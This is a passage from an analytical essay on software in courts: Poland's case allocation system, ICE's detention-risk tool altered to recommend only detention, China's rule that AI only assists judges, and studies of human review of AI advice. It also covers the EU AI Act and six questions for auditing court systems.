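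The court ruled on 15 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports the court's finding that a panel drawn by SLPS after a judge's release counts as an independent tribunal, even if that judge cannot contest the reallocation. The court added that the system should run on transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. However, the ruling concerns a judge released at her own request, so it offers less reassurance about one whom managers remove against her will.

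### A program that stopped recommending release

US law lets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) choose whether to detain or release many of the people it arrests for possible deportation while they wait for a hearing. Since 2013 ICE has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help make that choice. Immigration officers and their supervisors use the program, not judges. An agency can lawfully give its own officers instructions that a government must not give a judge, so the case is evidence of how software can apply a policy across many decisions, but not of interference with a court.

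An officer asks a newly detained person dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, according to *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a lawsuit over access to the agency's records. The program then makes a recommendation, which the officer can accept or override. Risk scores in American criminal courts work similarly, but a judge reads them.

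*Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 federal court opinion, describes how, according to the plaintiffs, ICE narrowed the program's recommendations. At first the program could recommend release on a promise to appear, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and release on a promise to appear in mid-2017, leaving detention as the only substantive recommendation. The Florida benefits form had a similar effect when it lacked an option that the law provided, but that may have been an oversight, whereas ICE removed options its officers already had. *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, a statement by the New York Civil Liberties Union, adds that the agency also changed the program to rate many people as high risk automatically, however long they had lived in the country.

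Releases in New York then almost stopped. The share of people released fell from between 30% and 40% in 2013–2014 to between 1% and 2% in 2018–2019, according to an expert analysis of ICE's data cited in Midpage's summary of *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020). Between 2013 and June 2017, about 47% of people whom the government itself rated as low risk were released, according to records obtained by NYCLU (2020).

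The software probably did not cause all of this fall. ICE used the same program across the country, while the lawsuit concerned a policy of the New York office. NYCLU (2020) alleged in the complaint that the office treated a recommendation to detain as practically binding, and that supervisors almost always ordered detention in the cases the program referred to them. Officers could still override the program, but this meant little when their superiors wanted everyone detained. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a university study of the agency's data, blames the officers, who detained low-risk people although the tool was supposed to discourage it. Comparing New York with offices that had the same altered program but no such policy would show how much the alteration alone contributed.

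### The search for a Chinese connection

Neither case shows evidence of Chinese influence. ICE introduced its program in 2013, three years before China's courts adopted the term "smart court". Wachowiec and Kalisz describe an ordinary tender and a private contractor in Poland. Governments can evidently come up with such tools without a foreign model, so similar software elsewhere does not prove that the idea came from China.

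The same caution applies to states that might compare judgments with a norm or score judges centrally, such as Kazakhstan, Russia, Turkey and Vietnam. The Polish and American cases don't show what courts in these countries do. Showing that China had exported its system to any of them would require evidence such as a contract for supervision software or the programme of a course teaching court leaders to use it. Evidence that a Chinese company had sold a court cameras or cloud storage would not show that China had exported deviation warnings.

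### What brought the practices to light

In the American case, journalists were the first to report that ICE had modified the tool, and the 2018 lawsuit over the agency's records cited one such report. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, the group requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act and had to sue to get them. The data gave it enough evidence to file a class action with the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, in February 2020. That spring a federal judge ordered ICE to drop the policy and assess each person individually.

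Campaigners in Poland won a description of the algorithm but not the data they needed to test particular draws, which may be why the accusations there remain unproven. The ministry that owns the system carried out the audit, and only after the government had changed.

Elections did not settle the matter in either country. Poland's new ministers criticised the program but kept it under their control. In New York, the NYCLU later accused ICE of defying the court's orders, and in March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers said that the practice had resumed. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) gives their figures for January 2024 to February 2025: one release, no offers of bond and a detention rate of 99.8%, which implies roughly 500 arrests. If these figures are right, most of the detentions probably took place under Joe Biden, although the lawsuit had dated the policy to Donald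 Trump's first term.

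## Which safeguards keep a judge independent of the system?

Journalists, campaigners and a lawsuit exposed the altered detention program in New York from outside. China's courts rely mainly on an internal safeguard, the rule that software may assist but a judge must decide. That rule limits the software much more than it limits the court leaders who read the output.

### The rule that AI only assists

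The Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued opinions on AI in the courts in December 2022. Under Article 5, AI may never decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and the people who decide a case are responsible for it. Users may choose whether to accept the software's help and may stop using it at any time.

The same article allows courts to use AI results as a reference both in trials and in trial supervision and management. A program that alerts a division chief to an unusual draft therefore complies with the rule, because the chief still chooses what to do about the alert.

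The right to opt out may not cover deviation warnings. Similar-case searches and drafting tools come under Article 8, on handling cases, and a judge could presumably decline to use them. Deviation warnings come under Article 10, on court management, along with tools for preventing corruption. The user of a management tool may be the judge's superior, and nothing in Article 10 lets the judge switch it off.

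Article 6 requires developers to make court AI explainable, testable and verifiable so that the responsible bodies can review it, but does not mention the parties to a case. Article 7 requires developers to build core socialist values into court AI at every stage, from research to daily operation. It applies to closed court systems, which China's rules for public chatbots probably do not cover.

Zhang Jun, the SPC's president, restated the rule to the national legislature in March 2026, and Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) described it as a red line. The rule takes up one sentence in the SPC's work report, right after a promise to supervise every case from start to finish. Zhang reported that court presidents and division chiefs had reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, equal to about 39% of the matters Chinese courts concluded that year. A judge who rejects the software's advice may therefore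 still have to persuade a superior.

In January 2026 the California Senate passed a similar bill, which would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. A ban on delegating decisions does not specify how much of the preparation software may do.

People close to Shenzhen's system worry about that preparation too. In May 2026 the city's intermediate court and three research institutions published a guide to AI agents in courts, which the law professor Zhuang Liu co-wrote. The guide limits AI to an assisting role, but the first risk it lists is that core judicial powers could become hollow. Yicai reports a similar fear among some court staff, who think that AI may go beyond assistance and influence the decision itself when it drafts judgments and suggests outcomes.

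### Is a human decision-maker enough?

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. People often follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and training reduces the problem without removing it. In some experiments, explaining the advice led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

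Green also objects that such rules shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the officers, even though the department had chosen to use the system and the chief admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. Chinese judges could end up in a similar position. They are responsible for their cases for life, and only judges can bear judicial responsibility, so a designer who chose a misleading reference set would bear none.

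Green found a logical difficulty in the *Loomis* ruling on risk scores. The Wisconsin court approved a score partly because it had not changed the sentence, but a score that never changes a sentence has no use. China's courts face the same difficulty with deviation warnings, which would be pointless if they never changed a draft, so the courts must expect the software to alter some judgments.

Much of Green's evidence comes from older tools that gave a prediction and little else. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer kind of tool. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles check up to 30,000 debt cases a year before the court grants a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the debtor does not respond. The court's lawyers have about four minutes to check each file against more than a dozen requirements.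 The researchers' assistant, built on the language model GPT-4.1, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on, so that a reviewer can look them up.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then each reviewed 12 cases, some with the assistant and some without. The average accuracy across seven groups of requirements was as follows.

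| Who reviewed the file | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Students alone | About 88% |
| The assistant alone | About 93% |
| Students with the assistant | About 94% |

Students with the assistant also worked 26% faster. They were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be chance. In theory, accuracy could have reached about 99% if the students and the assistant had made unrelated mistakes, and if students had always recognised the assistant's errors that they would have avoided alone. Real mistakes overlap because some files confuse everyone, so 99% was not quite achievable. The students caught most of the assistant's errors but accepted some that students working without it avoided.

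The evidence on the most serious defects is thin, because only 11 reviews in each group involved a flaw that should have blocked the judgment. Students alone caught eight of these flaws, and students with the assistant caught nine. The assistant helped more with claims for too much money, where students caught 17 of 18 with it and 11 without it.

These results narrow Green's objection without refuting it. People can supervise software fairly well when a question has a definite answer and the software shows them where to find it. For example, a judge can check the file for the date of a debtor's last payment. But there is no definite answer to whether a 12-month sentence is too lenient for a thief who repaid the victim, and a link to two similar cases will not show the judge how many courts decided otherwise.

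Judges with a general assistant also ask it for more than facts. In Pakistan's trial of JudgeGPT, judges used about a fifth of their requests to delegate substantive parts of judging, according to The Decoder. This does not seem to have made their judgments worse. Mehmood and colleagues had a language model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the trial began. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs for judges who had the assistant and were trained to use it, and in 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers together agreed with the model's choice about 71% of the time, which gives the measure some support, although a model may favor prose that a similar model helped to write.

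Green considers it promising to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice. Shenzhen's judges do roughly this when they reach a provisional result before the model writes the reasons, although they may already have read its summary. A deviation warning also comes after the judge has drafted a sentence. In this respect it is better designed than an American risk score, which a judge may read before forming a view. The greater danger is that the judge's superior may also read the warning, and neither the Los Angeles nor the Pakistani experiment tested the effect of that.

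Green would replace trust in the individual reviewer with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify the software in writing, with evidence that people can supervise it, and the public would have to approve it before anyone used it. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds the same lack of evidence in the rules for lawyers and litigants who use AI. Those rules call for training, checklists and human review, but not for the figures reviewers need to decide how closely to check the output. These figures would show how often the tools fail, how badly, and how easily a reader can notice.

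### Can outsiders check the judgments?

Zhuang Liu told Yicai that public scrutiny matters most for trust in the courts, and he wants courts to put every judgment online. The number of documents on the public judgments site fell by almost three quarters between 2020 and 2023 and has since recovered to a little over half its peak. In a recent survey of Chinese internet users, fewer than one in five were willing to trust language models in the justice system.

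| Year | Documents that courts put online |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023 | About 5.0 million |
| 2024 | 9.7 million |
| 2025 | 11.0 million |

Even if the documents from 2025 all belonged to different cases, they would cover only about 30% of the matters that courts concluded that year. Courts have good reason to withhold some of the rest, such as cases about children, and many matters end without a judgment worth publishing.

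Only court staff can search the internal library, which puts defence lawyers at a disadvantage in any argument about software. A lawyer who suspects that a reference set is too harsh can compare it only with what the courts chose to publish.

Some courts also made published judgments harder to use by replacing the names of judges and clerks with "XXX" and removing case numbers, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). After a public backlash, the SPC ordered them in January 2026 to stop. Hiding names can shield a judge from angry litigants, and for partly similar reasons France punishes people who profile judges. But without names, nobody outside the courts could repeat Wu's study of how much Beijing's judges differ, while court leaders could still see who had decided each case.

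The Los Angeles project shows that a small audit can uncover many errors when case files are public. Worledge and colleagues had law students examine 188 debt cases in which the court had already granted judgment. About 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. The court had approved all 92 randomly chosen requests, although six had blocking defects. Three students read each file, taking about 14 minutes each, so the audit took roughly 130 hours of reading.

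The errors in that audit were human, because the court had not used the assistant. They are still a useful baseline, since a court needs to know its own error rate to tell whether software has improved it. The same audit could not be done using China's public site, because it holds judgments and other court documents but not the evidence behind them.

### What outside standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies software for the administration of justice as high-risk. As Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) explains in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, this covers tools that help a judicial authority establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case, because bias, errors and opacity could affect the result. The Act permits these tools but imposes duties, including human oversight. A separate article requires organisations to ensure that their staff understand the AI they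 use, whatever its risk class.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for software of this kind.

Green's doubts apply here too, because the Commission defended its first draft of the Act by calling human oversight strictly necessary. The high-risk label also depends on what the software does for the court, not on who learns that a judge has disagreed with it. A court could build an accurate and well-documented system and still copy every alert to its president. European judges would have to rely on other law to prevent that, as the judges in Hesse did when they challenged the state's control of their network.

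The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which most European states belong, set out a principle of user control in its 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Judges should be able to examine the decisions and data behind a result and remain free to depart from it. Parties should be told whether AI has processed their case and be able to object. The charter does not bind states. UNESCO and the Council's advisory body of judges have since issued their own guidance for courts. A 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, which Mehmood and colleagues cite, also recommends that AI in courts remain under judges' responsibility and that judges receive training in it.

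China's 2022 opinions would meet a good part of these standards. Under them, the judge decides, users can opt out, and responsible bodies can inspect the system. The clearest shortfall is that the opinions leave out the parties to a case. But a court could formally satisfy most of these standards and still use software to direct its judges, because the standards deal mainly with the judge and the machine, and less with the people who run the machine.

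### Six questions to ask of any court system

The evidence from China, Europe and the Americas suggests six questions that a lawyer, legislator or judge could ask a court about its software.

1. Who owns the system? A court should be able to change or drop it without needing the consent of a ministry or a firm. Zheng Xi (2025), a law professor in Beijing, argues that technology companies in Chinese courts act as data processors, program controllers and even participants in judging, and wants to limit their role. American federal judges have a different problem. According to an article in Lawfare, they have no secure AI environment that the judiciary itself controls.
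2. Who picks the reference set? The court should publish which past cases or rules the software uses, and why, so that people who did not choose them can object.
3. Who sees when a judge departs from the advice? While a case is pending, that should be the judge alone, or the parties as well.
4. Does departing cost the judge anything? Giving reasons to the parties is part of a judge's job. A lower score, a frozen case or an awkward talk with the division chief is a penalty.
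5. Can the parties inspect the advice and contest it? When two American federal judges signed orders with invented material, it was the litigants who noticed, according to the R Street Institute.
6. Who audits the system? The auditor should not be the body that runs it, and needs the drafts and logs as well as the final judgments.

A court can ask these questions before it adopts a system. The table applies them to Shanghai's digital court, which is in daily use, and to the Los Angeles assistant, which was still a prototype when Worledge and colleagues tested it.

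| Question | Shanghai's digital court | Los Angeles assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns it? | The courts commission it and contractors build it | A university team built it with the court's help, on a commercial model |
| Who picks the reference set? | Court staff, who propose the rules and mark the test answers | The team and court staff, who turned a published statute into a checklist |
| Who sees departures? | The judge and colleagues on the case, while managers see response figures | The researchers recorded every answer, and the court has yet to set a rule |
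| What does departing cost? | An investigation, if a serious error follows an ignored warning | Nothing in the experiment |
| Can parties contest the advice? | They do not see the warnings | The statute and files are public, but few debtors take part |
| Who audits it? | The courts themselves | The team that built it |

Shanghai's safeguards are better in some details than the table suggests. Under the Shanghai courts' specification for the second phase, a judge can look up the rules the software uses to extract the facts of a case and can correct those facts by hand. Few American judges could do both with a commercial risk score. But according to the same document, the digital court began as a way to supervise trials, and the assistant for judges was added later as an extension. A judge who knows this has reason to wonder who else will read the corrections.

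The Los Angeles project has a sounder reference set because the researchers had students label the cases afresh instead of copying the court's past decisions. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in the random sample, so a program trained on its decisions would have learned to approve nearly everything. A warning system that compares each draft with past judgments lacks this correction and treats whatever the courts have usually done as the standard.

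The American system falls short on other questions. Its builders also evaluated it, although they published their method and results. Debtors respond in only 6% of debt cases in the Los Angeles court, so a right to contest the software would help few of them. The design could also make the law harder to change. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which is evidence of what somebody said outside court. To adopt that reading, they would have to get the assistant rewritten, and Worledge and colleagues treat such technological lock-in as an unsolved problem.

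The two courts also use software for very different decisions, and a fair comparison has to account for corruption. In 2025 the authorities punished 1,004 Chinese court staff for abusing their power over trials and enforcement, according to the SPC's work report. A court that kept every departure secret from everyone would protect corrupt judges along with honest ones.

Changing the timing of supervision could reconcile the two aims. While a case is pending, the software could warn only the judge and keep a log. Once the judgment is final, inspectors outside the judge's chain of command could look for patterns, such as a lawyer whose clients nearly always receive suspended sentences. Chinese courts can reopen final judgments, so they could still correct a case in which the judge had taken a bribe, but the victim would wait longer for justice. The SPC instead prefers supervision while the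 case is pending.

Later inspection would protect a judge in Shanghai from a division chief, but not from the SPC, which would still influence the norm and could direct the inspectors. The defendant would gain more if the court placed each warning in the case file, along with the list of earlier cases it was based on. The defence could then argue that the list left out people who had repaid their victims, and an appeal court would have to consider the argument on the record.
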